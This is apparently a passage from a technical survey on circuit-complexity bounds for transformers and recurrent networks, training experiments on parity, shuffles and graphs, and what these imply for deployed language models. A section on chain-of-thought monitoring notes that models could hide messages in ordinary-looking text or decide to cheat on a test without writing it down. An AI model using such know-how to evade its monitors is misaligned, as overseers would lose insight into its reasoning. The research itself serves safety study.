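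The model in the proof is a single attention layer without softmax. At the start, it is slightly more likely to move forwards along an edge than backwards, and it sometimes jumps elsewhere. Suppose a fixed share c of the training examples are easy, meaning that they start within a fixed distance of the end. The paper proves that after training for a time proportional to n²/(cε²), each step goes forwards with probability at least 1 − ε from any starting node, including those much farther from the end than the easy examples. Long chains need a small ε, because a model that steps forwards with probability 0.99 takes 100 forward steps in a row only 37% of the time. The proof also requires the remaining examples to be sufficiently hard, though the paper suggests that this condition is unnecessary.

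If every training example instead starts at least a fixed fraction of n away from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n. This happens because the model is equally likely to reach either end after a jump, so the reward no longer depends on how good its steps were. If the model jumps with probability 10% at each step, 59% of its attempts from five steps away contain no jump, but only about 1 in 38,000 do from 100 steps away.

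The model could also solve the task with other weights, for example by wandering back and forth on the right chain until it reaches the end. The reward doesn't depend on the number of steps, so it doesn't favour the direct route, but training with easy examples still leads the model to take that route. The proof relies on several simplifications, including exact gradients, a symmetric starting point and fixed weights for part of the layer, but the effect persisted in experiments without most of them. A Qwen language model trained on arithmetic puzzles also did far better on hard puzzles when its training included easy ones.

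Both theorems about learning a chain of thought concern a task that a suitable chain makes easy. In Abbe and colleagues' task, every training graph is equally hard and the network starts from random weights. In the more favourable theorem, the model already has a slight tendency in the right direction, and easy examples let the reward strengthen it. Pretrained language models usually have some such tendency, so this theorem may be closer to their situation, even though it covers only a single attention layer.

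### Programs, circuits and the number of examples

Uniformity also affects how much data a learner needs. A program for parity contains one loop and has the same length for every n. A circuit for parity on 1,024 bits has 4,092 gates and takes more than 100,000 bits to describe. The number of examples in the general formula grows with the length of the description, so a learner that looks for short programs may need far fewer examples.

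Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2022), in *PAC-Learning Gains of Turing Machines over Circuits and Neural Networks*, compare a learner that picks the shortest program consistent with the data with one that picks the shortest circuit. If the programs can run for any length of time, the circuit learner needs at least about 2ⁿ/n times as many examples for some functions. These functions are extremely slow to compute. A short program defines each of them by searching for a function that no small circuit even approximates.

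If the programs must run in polynomial time, the circuit learner can still need almost n times as many examples. Whether the factor can be much larger, such as n¹·⁰¹, is tied to open problems. Proving that it can from the usual guarantee about description length would show that some problem in P needs circuits of size n^(1+τ) for some τ > 0, a stronger bound than the new one for deciding whether all items in a list are different. If the factor never grows faster than n^(1+γ) for any γ > 0, then P ≠ NP.

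The neural networks in this comparison use each weight only once. Recurrent networks and transformers apply the same weights at every position, much as a program repeats a loop, so they can express some rules for long inputs in a short description. Pinon and colleagues also ignore the time needed to find the shortest program or circuit, and the cryptographic results still apply to that search.

*From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) observes that most expressivity results are detached from learnability, and tries to connect constructions with data more directly. Its constructions come from C-RASP, a small programming language that describes what transformers can compute. If random weights for a small transformer implement the target with probability p, a learner that keeps drawing weights until they fit the data needs about ln(1/p)/ε examples to reach error ε. A simple construction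 with few constraints on its weights therefore implies that the learner needs relatively few examples. But the learner also needs about 1/p draws, and p is usually exponentially small in the number of constrained weights.

### How far a limit on all weights reaches

Expressivity theorems also constrain learning, because a limit that holds for every setting of the weights holds whatever the training method. How much a theorem rules out depends on its exact form. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), for example, proves that if TC0 ≠ NC1, then "for sufficiently large T" no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can follow T shuffles. The theorem applies to every trained transformer of this kind, but T may have to exceed the length of any input the transformer will ever receive.

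What such a theorem does predict is how a network must grow. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on shuffles and recorded the greatest length n at which each depth still worked. With vectors of 512 entries and between 6 and 24 layers, the results fit

depth = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8.

The slope is close to the construction's four layers per doubling. By this fit, 24 layers are enough for about 300 shuffles, whereas the construction needs 24 layers for fewer than 32. Training produced a shallower solution at these lengths, which is possible because a construction shows only that a certain depth is sufficient.

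Adding width was far less effective, as the theory predicts. At six layers, the fit was n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7, where w is the width, so doubling the width added about seven shuffles. Extrapolated to 1,024 shuffles, the two formulas give 33 layers or a width of about 2¹⁴⁸. The conjecture TC0 ≠ NC1 implies only that no polynomial width is enough, and the exponential rate and the constants come from the experiment.

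Failure in training, by contrast, does not prove that no weights would work, because training may have missed suitable ones. He and colleagues trained transformers on A₄ × Z₅, a group of 60 elements for which shallow circuits exist. Without a chain of thought, the networks learned only the part of the answer that depends on counting. Someone who saw only the low accuracy might have concluded that the problem was outside TC0.

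Success at one length is also not evidence against the conjecture, since a deep enough network can succeed at that length even if the conjecture is true. Evidence against it would require networks of one fixed depth that keep solving longer lists of shuffles while their width grows only polynomially. Bounds with explicit constants, such as the memory bound for lookups by recurrent networks, are easier to apply because they hold for a given network at a given length, however it is trained.

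## Experiments with trained networks

Researchers have trained small networks on many of the problems used in these proofs. The results show how well a problem's circuit class predicts what such networks learn.

### Deciding whether a graph is a tree

Wen, Dang and Lyu trained networks with about 0.5, 1 and 2 million parameters on IsTree. They compared Mamba, a recurrent design, with LLaMA-type transformers and with Mamba networks that had one transformer layer on top. As in the proof about Alice and Bob, each graph consisted of two stars and one extra edge. The graphs had 16, 32 or 64 nodes. Every network trained on at least a million examples, or on five million if it did not converge with fewer.

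Some networks were trained on graphs followed directly by the answer. Others were trained on examples that also included either a written depth-first search or a series of search queries with the edges they returned. With answers alone, neither Mamba nor the transformer learned the task, even at 16 nodes. With a written search, the transformers consistently did better than Mamba, whose accuracy fell sharply as the graphs grew. With search queries, all the networks were almost always right. Adding one transformer layer to Mamba made it perform as well as the transformers.

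No asymptotic bound can explain the failure at 16 nodes, because a transformer with only a few layers can classify the graphs in this experiment however many nodes they have. It can use attention to find the extra edge, which is the only one that touches neither hub, then look up the hub of each end node and compare the two. Deciding whether an arbitrary graph is a tree is much harder. That problem is complete for L, so no log-precision transformer can solve it in one pass at every size unless TC0 = L.

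The network could also have memorised the answers. With 16 nodes, Alice's string has 14 bits and the extra edge has 13 possible positions, which gives 2¹⁴ × 13 = 212,992 graphs. If the examples were uniformly random, a million of them would include about 99% of these graphs, though not with their edges in every order. A table of all the answers takes 26 KiB, while half a million 16-bit parameters take about 1 MB.

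The failure is therefore in training. The answer depends on whether two particular bits differ, and no single edge gives any information about whether they do. A written search replaces this one difficult prediction with many easy ones. The success with search queries also suggests that Mamba's difficulty with the written search was in recalling edges, even though 61 bits of memory could have been enough for the largest graphs.

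### Questions about several paragraphs

Wen, Dang and Lyu also tested three pretrained language models of similar size. One was Phi-1.5, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters. The other two, a Mamba model and a hybrid with four attention layers, were trained to imitate Phi-1.5. The test used 350 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer requires facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. All three models had answered these questions correctly when given only the two necessary paragraphs. They then used a chain of thought to answer the same questions with up to six irrelevant paragraphs added.

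When the paragraphs were in random order, all three models became less accurate as the number of paragraphs grew, and Mamba declined most. When the two necessary paragraphs always came last, accuracy stayed stable, so the length of the text alone does not explain the decline. The selection of questions does not explain it either. The questions were chosen so that every model was perfect at two paragraphs, which meant accuracy could not rise from there, but the same selection applied when accuracy stayed stable.

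This supports the general idea that recurrent models have trouble retrieving facts from earlier text, but it does not test the memory bound. Eight paragraphs are roughly 1,000 tokens, which would take about 17,000 bits to store even if the tokens were random, and recurrent language models of this size usually have millions of bits of memory. The bound concerns what could fit in that memory, but a trained model also has to select what to store before it processes the question.

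### Parity with hints

London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers to compute the parity of strings with 20 to 300 bits. Such a network can solve the task by counting the 1s, since a few hundred hidden units are enough to determine whether a count of up to 300 is odd or even. But when training provided labels only for the final answer, no network did better than guessing at any length, with or without pause tokens.

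London and Kanade therefore added hints, which are labels for intermediate results. For networks with n pause tokens, the label at the j-th pause token was 1 if the string contained at least j ones and 0 otherwise. If t₁, t₂, ... are these labels, then parity is t₁ − t₂ + t₃ − ..., so the last step needs only a weighted sum. For example, a string with three ones has t₁ = t₂ = t₃ = 1 and zeros after that, so its parity is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.

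When every token could see the whole string, networks without pause tokens got the same hints. They were nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, but networks with pause tokens did better at greater lengths. In an ordinary decoder without pause tokens, only the last token can count the 1s in the whole string, so London and Kanade gave these networks the running parity as a hint. The networks' accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits.

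The experiment thus changes two things at once for the ordinary decoder, which lacks pause tokens and gets different hints. These hints are also harder, because each label is itself a parity. The comparison between pause tokens and full visibility is fairer because both use the same hints, but it uses only three random seeds. Circuit classes don't predict any of these differences, because parity is in TC0 and all of these designs can compute it at the tested lengths.

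### Majorities of majorities

A similar pattern appears in a task that requires more depth. Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026), in *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*, trained four-layer transformers on trees in which each node takes the majority value of its three children. Given the bits at the leaves, the network must output the value at the root. A majority of three bits becomes the AND of the other two if one bit is fixed at 0, and their OR if it is fixed at 1. Large trees can therefore evaluate any formula in NC1, so the problem is outside TC0 if TC0 ≠ NC1.

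The networks had about 794,000 parameters and trained on 20,000 random examples for each tree size. For comparison, a simpler network received only the proportion of 1s among the leaves.

| Leaves | Simple network, proportion of 1s only | Transformer, label for the root only | Transformer, labels for all subtrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 80.0% | 79.7% | 99.96% |
| 81 | 75.7% | 75.8% | 99.36% |
| 243 | 70.6% | 70.7% | 77.2% |
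| 729 | 68.3% | 68.4% | 68.7% |

With a label only for the root, the transformer had apparently learned only to count 1s. Shuffling the leaves of a test tree barely changed the transformer's accuracy, although this usually destroys the information about which leaves belong together. Adding markers to the input to show where each subtree ended did not help. The network learned the task at 27 and 81 leaves only when Liu and colleagues also added a label at each marker for the value of that subtree.

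The conditional limit on transformers does not explain the failure at 27 leaves, because the tree has only three levels and a four-layer network can compute one level per layer. Even at 729 leaves, the results suggest that the failure came from training. Of the 364 subtree labels, 243 are majorities of just three neighbouring bits, so a network that had learned only these would have got at least two thirds of the labels right. The trained network got 53% right.

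### Shuffles at fixed depth

The shuffling problem is the most direct test of the conjecture-based limit, and results on it differ widely. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* reports the greatest success. Its experiments covered 19 finite-state machines, including the 120 shuffles of five objects (S₅) and the 60 even ones (A₅). The inputs were random sequences of length 100, labelled with the machine's state after each symbol. Transformers with up to 16 layers exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences for every machine. They were trained on at most a million sequences, far too few for memorisation to explain that accuracy.

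This result is compatible with TC0 ≠ NC1, because combining 100 shuffles in pairs takes seven rounds, and 16 layers allow two layers per round. The accuracies are also the best of 20 runs. Training was unstable, and some networks became less accurate as it continued.

These solutions did not carry over well to other inputs. Transformers trained on parity, using strings with equal numbers of 0s and 1s on average, made more mistakes when 1s were rarer or more common, and their accuracy fell sharply on longer strings. An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps, stayed perfectly accurate in both tests. So did a transformer that wrote out the running state and favoured recent tokens in its attention. A transformer that counts 1s has to learn separately whether each count is odd or even, so it can fail on counts it has rarely seen.

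*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) reports the opposite result on the same shuffling problem. Its transformers had two or six layers and a width of 128, and were trained for 20,000 steps with five random seeds. They failed on shuffles of five objects even at the lengths used in training. Both papers tested designs in TC0, but with different depths, numbers of runs and training procedures.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, systematically varied network depth. They used three groups of 60 elements: A₅, addition modulo 60, and A₄ × Z₅, which combines the even shuffles of four objects with addition modulo 5. If TC0 ≠ NC1, only the problem for A₅ is outside TC0. For sequences of up to about 20 elements, they recorded the fewest layers a network needed to get more than 90% of the sequences entirely right.

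One-layer recurrent networks solved the task for all three groups at every tested length. Transformers, Mamba and the older state-space model S4 needed more layers as the A₅ sequences grew, as the theory suggests. But they also needed more layers for longer A₄ × Z₅ sequences, even though that problem has constant-depth circuits. At a given depth, transformers and Mamba did at least as well on A₄ × Z₅ as on A₅, so the complexity class may have had some effect. The three architectures needed more layers for longer sequences when the order of the elements mattered, as it does in A₅ and A₄ × Z₅ but not in addition, and this simpler rule fits the growth in depth better than complexity class does.

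It is unclear whether the A₄ × Z₅ result is a failure of training. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* proves that constant-depth transformers can solve the problem, but they may need many more layers than the one to four in this experiment.

Results also depend heavily on chance. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) followed five four-layer transformers with 3.2 million parameters each, trained on S₅ sequences of length 100 with different random seeds. After 20,000 updates, only two had learned to tell even permutations from odd ones. In a related test of three recurrent networks, two tracked the state almost exactly within 16,000 updates, while the third could only narrow it down to three candidates. The result of a single run may therefore depend more on the seed than on the network's design.

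Writing out every intermediate state makes the problem much easier. In experiments by He and colleagues, small transformers trained to write each running product of A₅ shuffles were 100% accurate at every length from 8 to 128. When the networks wrote only every k-th product, they did not solve the task. Combining a fixed number k of shuffles requires only a finite table, so the limits of circuit classes do not rule out a solution.

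He and colleagues also removed the chain of thought from the trained networks at test time. Accuracy fell to chance on every group, including those with constant-depth circuits. So a network may depend on its chain of thought only because it learned no other method.

### Predicting longer inputs from a task's class

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues tested whether the Chomsky hierarchy predicts which networks succeed on inputs longer than those they were trained on. The hierarchy sorts languages by the kind of memory a program needs to recognise them: regular languages need only a fixed amount, context-free languages need a stack, and harder languages need a tape. The researchers trained thousands of networks on 15 tasks. LSTMs succeeded on regular tasks and on some that require counting, but only networks with an added stack or tape succeeded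 on harder ones. The hierarchy predicted the results of transformers less well, because they failed even on some regular tasks such as parity. It also classes both parity and the shuffles of five objects as regular, although circuit complexity separates them if TC0 ≠ NC1.

Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, made more precise predictions for one family of recurrent networks. In a diagonal state-space model, each layer updates every memory entry separately, multiplying it by one number and adding another, both of which depend on the current token. They proved, without relying on any conjecture, that with finite precision and complex numbers, one layer can track exactly those groups in which the order of combining elements does not matter. With k layers, the network can track a group if and only if the group breaks down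 into a chain of k such parts.

Two layers can together track shuffles of three objects, the group S₃, though neither layer could do so alone. These shuffles correspond to rotating a triangle and turning it over. The first layer stores which side faces up as +1 or −1, and changes the sign whenever the triangle turns over. The second layer stores the triangle's angle. For a rotation, it adds 120° if the first layer holds +1 and subtracts 120° if it holds −1.

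To compare this theory with training, Shakerinava and colleagues trained five recurrent designs, each with one and two layers, on nine groups. They were ordinary Mamba, a Mamba variant that allows negative multipliers, two designs with complex multipliers, and a standard recurrent network. Training used sequences of up to 60 elements, and tests went up to 1,000. A result counts as a success here if the best of three seeds was more than 90% accurate at length 100 or beyond. The 90 combinations of design, depth and group divide as follows:

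| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Weights exist that work at every length | 37 | 12 |
| No such weights exist | 0 | 41 |

The exact theory of what these designs can represent therefore correctly predicted 78 of the 90 results. TC0 alone would have been a much worse guide. All four diagonal designs are in TC0, as are eight of the nine groups. Predicting success whenever the class allows it would have been right 45 times, while always predicting failure would have been right 53 times. The TC0 bound does not imply success, however, because it only limits what a network can do.

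The remaining group, A₅, is the only one where the conjecture about TC0 predicts failure for the diagonal designs. All of them failed, but so did the standard recurrent networks, which can represent the solution. The failures on A₅ are therefore weak evidence that the diagonal designs failed because of the limit on what they can represent.

The 12 failures with suitable weights include both complex two-layer designs on S₃. When Shakerinava and colleagues started one of these designs close to the known solution, training succeeded, and the network remained accurate on sequences at least four times as long as those in training. Good weights for S₃ thus seem to be surrounded by a region from which training can reach them, but training from random weights did not enter it. Hahn and Rofin, by contrast, described isolated weights for parity in transformers.

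Other recurrent designs can learn harder groups. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) presents shuffles as records of a Python session in which variables swap values. Transformers learned the task only with frequent labels for the state. Only a version of DeltaNet, a recurrent design whose memory entries can mix, learned it reliably. This version allows negative multipliers, so a layer can reflect its memory, and a reflection can swap two entries while leaving the others unchanged. In one trained network, a single part of layer 12 consistently used reflections.

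*Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) reports that its new recurrent design solved A₅ with a fixed number of layers, and that no other parallel-trainable design in the comparison did so. Both results agree with the theory, since mixing or nonlinear updates can take a recurrent network beyond TC0. They also show that such updates can make a difference at sizes for which the theorems give no predictions.

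### Following lines in images

The image generators give a similar result in a very different setting. Zhang and colleagues compared plain flow matching with self-conditioning, using the same backbone, training data and total training computation. In the main task, the network must colour five lines that change places at each of 50 stages. The score is the average number of stages before the first one with a wrongly coloured line.

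Both samplers scored 0 with one sampling step. The self-conditioned sampler scored 49.84 with ten steps, advancing the solution by about five stages per step on average, and it reached the maximum score of 50. The plain sampler scored 7.66 with six steps and remained below 8 even with 50 steps.

The theorem about plain flow matching predicts this kind of plateau for large enough puzzles. It does not imply the plateau here, because the trained network's estimated L is too large for the bound to restrict a sampler with so few steps. The experiment supports the idea behind the theorem, that small changes between steps carry too little information forward, but it does not test the bound itself.

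Self-conditioning also helped on tasks where the TC0 limit gives no reason to expect a difference. In long multiplication, the network with self-conditioning passed 90% accuracy using less than half the available training computation, while the plain sampler never reached that level. Multiplication is in TC0, so a log-precision backbone could in principle solve it in a single call. Across mazes, Sudoku and three other kinds of visual puzzle, self-conditioning raised average accuracy from 65.9% to 76.7%, and Sudoku improved most, by 19.5 percentage points. The simplest explanation for all these results is that the sampler works better when it can pass on its latest guess.

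### Four outcomes

The table sorts some of the main results by whether a design has suitable weights at every input length and whether it was accurate in the experiment. Some entries depend on the assumption that TC0 ≠ NC1.

| | Accurate at the tested lengths | Inaccurate at the tested lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Weights exist for every length | Transformers that write every running product of A₅ shuffles; one-layer recurrent networks on A₅; one-layer complex diagonal networks on addition | Transformers without written steps on 16-node graphs made of two stars; two-layer transformers without hints on parity; two-layer complex diagonal networks on S₃ |
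| No such weights exist | Transformers with up to 16 layers on 100 shuffles; four-layer transformers with subtree labels on 27 and 81 leaves | Mamba on parity; transformers with two or six layers on S₅; four-layer transformers without subtree labels on 27 leaves; plain flow matching on 50 stages of line tracing |

Failures in the bottom row can have causes other than a lack of suitable weights. Suitable weights existed for the four-layer transformers on 27 leaves, and training found them once subtree labels were provided. A network can lack suitable weights for very long inputs and still fail on short ones for a different reason. Mamba's failure on parity fits the missing-weights explanation better, because the bound applies to finite precision and the test inputs were much longer than the training inputs.

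None of the experiments contradicts a circuit bound, but few could have done so. At the tested sizes, a network's circuit class was often a poor predictor of success, since networks failed on problems inside their class and succeeded on problems outside it. The class was more reliable for comparing designs. For instance, recurrent networks needed fewer layers than transformers for A₅, and self-conditioning allowed more stages of line tracing.

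For transformers that answer in one pass, the number of layers relative to log₂ n predicted success better than whether the problem was in TC0. On longer inputs, success depended on whether the network had learned to update a state one step at a time. The most consistent predictor of successful training was whether the data included intermediate results. Training on the star graphs, parity and the smaller majority trees failed without intermediate results and succeeded with them, although the complexity class of each problem stayed the same.

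## What the theorems say about deployed language models

AI safety researchers use bounds on circuit depth to argue that hard reasoning has to appear in a language model's chain of thought, where people can read it. Others use complexity theory to argue that agents built from language models cannot reliably carry out difficult tasks, or that learning from data cannot produce human-like intelligence.

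### Reasoning that has to be written down

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues summed up the safety argument as "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks". Within one pass of a transformer, information moves only upwards through a fixed number of layers. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a token. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than one pass allows, the model must write down some intermediate results, and a monitor can read them.

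*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies how much serial computation a model can do between readable points. The paper treats a model's whole run as one large circuit whose gates each combine at most two numbers, and it counts the tokens as readable. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between readable points in the shallowest circuit of polynomial size. Adding d numbers, for example, takes about log₂ d levels of gates, because each gate can add only two. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the depth is at most 4,490 with one billion parameters and at most 11,662 with 27 billion.

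A close variant by Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, comes with a rough formula for standard transformers:

depth ≈ L(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the width and S the number of tokens. A model with 80 layers, width 8,192 and a million tokens of context has a depth of about 7,100. This number has grown slowly over the years, and no open-weight model with a chain of thought exceeds 17,000. It would jump if models passed hidden vectors from one step to the next instead of tokens. A thousand such steps would multiply the depth by a thousand, to about seven million.

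These figures limit how much serial work a model can do between tokens. To conclude that a particular task must be written out, one also needs to know that it requires more depth than that, and theory offers very little help. The strongest classical lower bound for an explicit problem, which Håstad proved in 1998, is about 3 log₂ n levels of two-input gates, or 60 levels for a million bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to planning problems that, under widely believed conjectures, have no circuits of logarithmic depth, but those conjectures don't give a specific depth bound for a plan of realistic length. At practical sizes, the claim that a task is too serial for one pass is therefore empirical.

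Text that carries a calculation can also be incomprehensible. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if pretraining gave it its meaning, even if reinforcement learning later garbles the chain of thought. They chose this rule so that developers can calculate a model's depth before training it. Transformers can in principle hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Some of what a monitor looks for, such as a decision to cheat on a test, may take so few steps that the model doesn't need to write it down.

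A narrower version of the argument does hold. If a task needs more consecutive steps than a model can perform between tokens, some of the intermediate results must pass through the tokens.

### Erasing the chain

He and colleagues prove two theorems about the properties such a chain must have. By the first, if a shallow circuit imitates a model's chains, the model's accuracy can exceed the task's ceiling by at most the statistical distance between the imitations and the real chains. If TC0 ≠ NC1, the ceiling is close to 1/60 on long random lists of the 60 even shuffles of five objects. The distance must then be at least about 98% for a model that is always right on these lists, so a shallow circuit cannot even roughly reproduce its chains. By the second theorem, one more pass must be enough to read the answer from the finished chain, because the model itself uses only one pass to produce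 the answer from it.

He and colleagues also gave the shuffling problem to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, describing it as a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. With its full chain of thought, the largest model named the final orientation correctly for 62% of lists with four rotations and 29% of lists with eight. When filler replaced the chain of thought, no model got more than 3% right at any length, and random guessing would get 1.7% right.

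The theorem about erased chains is consistent with this result but does not explain it, because a model with dozens of layers has far more depth than it needs to compose four rotations. The models also did no better on addition modulo 60, which shallow circuits can do at every length.

Nobody knows how well language models can do on competition mathematics without a chain of thought. Replacing the chain with filler lowered the accuracy of four open-weight models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 82 points on AIME 2024, an American school competition. When Qwen3-32B had to answer after the first quarter, half or three quarters of its chain, it got 13%, 33% and 60% of the AIME problems right. Those partial chains already stated the answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases.

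Shuffling the sentences in a chain of thought barely hurt performance, but shuffling its tokens hurt as much as deleting the whole chain. He and colleagues attribute the damage from shuffling tokens to the final pass, which they say is too shallow to put them back in order. But a random shuffle also destroys information about their order, so a deeper network might do no better.

The experiments show that these models relied on their chains of thought, but not whether a model of the same size could learn to manage without one.

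### Answering at once

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. One set was computer-generated arithmetic with five to seven operations, such as (77 − −56) − (−65 − ...). The other contained 907 mostly easy competition problems. Some prompts stated the problem once, and others stated it several times.

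| Model | Arithmetic, stated once | Arithmetic, stated ten times | Competition problems, stated once | Competition problems, stated five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 5.3% | 6.5% | 9.7% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.2% | 20.2% | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 42.7% | 35.1% | 39.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0% | 54.7% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 45.2% | 51.2% |

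Filler worked about as well as repetition for the best Claude models. Opus 4.5 also reached 51% on the competition problems when the prompt ended with either the numbers from 1 to 300 or 300 words of meaningless Latin. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, it solved 91%.

The gain from filler is consistent with the theory of pause tokens, which add parallel computation to a forward pass but no depth. The theory does not predict which models benefit. On the arithmetic, filler gave GPT-4 no measurable gain and reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 32%, although repeating the problem raised Gemini's accuracy to 68%.

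If a model reaches a certain accuracy without writing out its reasoning, this proves that a shallow circuit of the model's size can reach it too. But that circuit may simply contain the answers. On older benchmarks, including MATH and past AIME papers, Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 got 80–90% right without reasoning, and that its success did not depend on a problem's difficulty. This suggests memorisation, which is why the test used less familiar problems. MATH-500 is part of MATH, so memorised answers may also account for some of the 13–33% that the open-weight models kept when their chains of thought were removed.

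Invented facts avoid this problem. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts, then asked questions that required combining two of them. The models failed without written steps when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was already familiar. Both kinds of question take two steps, so circuit depth cannot explain the difference, which must have more to do with how the models had learned the facts.

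A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In the newest measurement, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without written reasoning between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone. Using data up to April 2026, the same team had predicted more than 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

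The estimate is uncertain because Astra solves nearly everything in the test set. The team calculated that if the set had also included tasks of 32, 64 and 128 hours, and Astra had failed them all, the estimate would be an hour, with a range from 11 minutes to 5.9 hours. But Astra is clearly better than earlier models at serial tasks. It did much better at chains of lookups, for example, though it still did badly on some number puzzles such as Sudoku.

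### What the TC0 bound predicts

These results are consistent with the TC0 bound, and a time horizon of ten hours would be too. The bound takes effect only beyond some input length, which may exceed the model's context, and the time a person needs for a problem does not measure input length. A problem may take a person half an hour because it involves many small calculations that a transformer can do in parallel, or because the person has to rediscover a method that the model has stored in its weights.

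Astra's design is not public, but press reports suggest it is a looped transformer. Raschka points out that such loops add hidden computation before each token, just as ordinary layers do, and don't by themselves suppress the chain of thought. A log-precision model with a fixed number of loops also remains in TC0. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think the depth could still be two or three times that of Astra's immediate predecessors, and that this increase may help explain why Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor.

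How much a model gains from doubling its depth depends on the task. If each step has to wait for the previous one, twice the depth allows twice as many steps. The gain is far larger when the model can combine neighbouring steps in pairs. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for shuffles, 40 layers are enough for a list of 256 shuffles, and 80 layers are enough for 262,144. So even if we knew Astra's exact depth, we could not tell from it how much reasoning the model can do without writing, and direct measurements are the better guide.

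### A bound for one pass and a claim about agents

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, draw a much broader conclusion from the number of operations in a pass. A transformer that reads N tokens as vectors of d numbers performs on the order of N²d operations, whatever the tokens mean. They argue that it therefore cannot correctly carry out a task that requires more operations than that. Their main theorem states that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of size n < N and complexity n³ or higher, a language model, or an agent based on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". They count accidentally correct answers as hallucinations too. They add that a second agent cannot in general check the first one's work, because checking is often at least as hard as the task.

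The proof uses the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns published in 1965. The theorem shows that a program with substantially more time can solve problems that no program can solve with less. This establishes a limit on any fixed model that answers yes or no after one pass, without any unproved assumption.

It does not show that the tasks people actually set are beyond that limit. The hierarchy theorem constructs its hard problem by diagonalisation, and *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) warns that theorems of this kind need careful discussion before anyone draws practical conclusions from them. Two of Sikka and Sikka's examples fall inside their own bound:

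- Multiplying two n × n matrices by the school method takes n³ multiplications, but a prompt that lists both matrices has at least 2n² tokens. For n = 100, that is a million multiplications, while N² is already 400 million.
- Listing all strings of k symbols takes exponential time because the list is exponentially long. Counting them, which Sikka and Sikka treat as equally hard, takes only a few multiplications. There are 2³⁰ strings of 30 bits, and one can find that number by squaring and multiplying.

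The formula N²d is also a poor estimate of the number of operations a model performs. Sikka and Sikka measured about 109 billion operations when a Llama model with three billion parameters processed 17 tokens. For that input and the model's width of 3,072, N²d is less than a million. At this length, nearly all the operations come from multiplying each token's vector by the weights, which takes about 6.4 billion operations per token.

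More importantly, the bound does not apply to a model that generates reasoning tokens before it answers. Each token requires another pass, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning by the same small model take at least 64 trillion operations. A single step of a long calculation can be very simple, so a transformer that generates polynomially many tokens can solve every problem in P, including those that need n³ or n¹⁰ steps.

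Sikka and Sikka give two reasons for doubting that reasoning models escape their limit. The first is that each step still has the same bounded complexity, which is true but irrelevant when the number of steps can grow. The second is that real token budgets are far too small for many tasks. This objection is sound, but it depends on the budget and the task and does not follow from the theorem. They cite Apple researchers' experiments on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n discs. The solution for 20 discs has more than a million moves, so writing it out can exceed a model's output limit, although a model that can run code can print every move with a program of a few lines.

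Tools also increase the computation available, because a program that an agent starts can run for billions of steps while the model writes nothing. Sikka and Sikka's example of an uncheckable claim is that a given route through 20 cities is the shortest. They count about 10¹⁷ routes to compare. A method that Bellman, Held and Karp published in 1962 builds up the best partial routes and needs only about 20² × 2²⁰ steps, or 420 million. An agent can write this program and run it on a laptop. The method is impractical for 200 cities. Other exact methods can often solve problems of that size, though no known polynomial-time method works for every map.

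Checking is sometimes easier than solving. He and colleagues observe that a single pass can check a chain of thought if each step follows simply from the input and a bounded number of earlier steps. The pass checks all the steps in parallel and combines the results with one AND. A model that could not follow a million shuffles in one pass might in principle verify a written record of the arrangement after each shuffle. This advantage disappears if the record skips the hard steps.

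Sikka and Sikka concede that several models working together can achieve more than one, and they mention systems that combine models with more rigorous methods. The claim that remains after these corrections is that an agent, like any other computer, cannot solve every instance of a task that requires more computation than its passes and tools perform in total.

### Learning to behave like a person

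Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that training is the obstacle to human-like AI. They reject the common view that such AI is inevitable in the near future, and conclude that systems built in the short run can only be "decoys" that superficially resemble human thinking.

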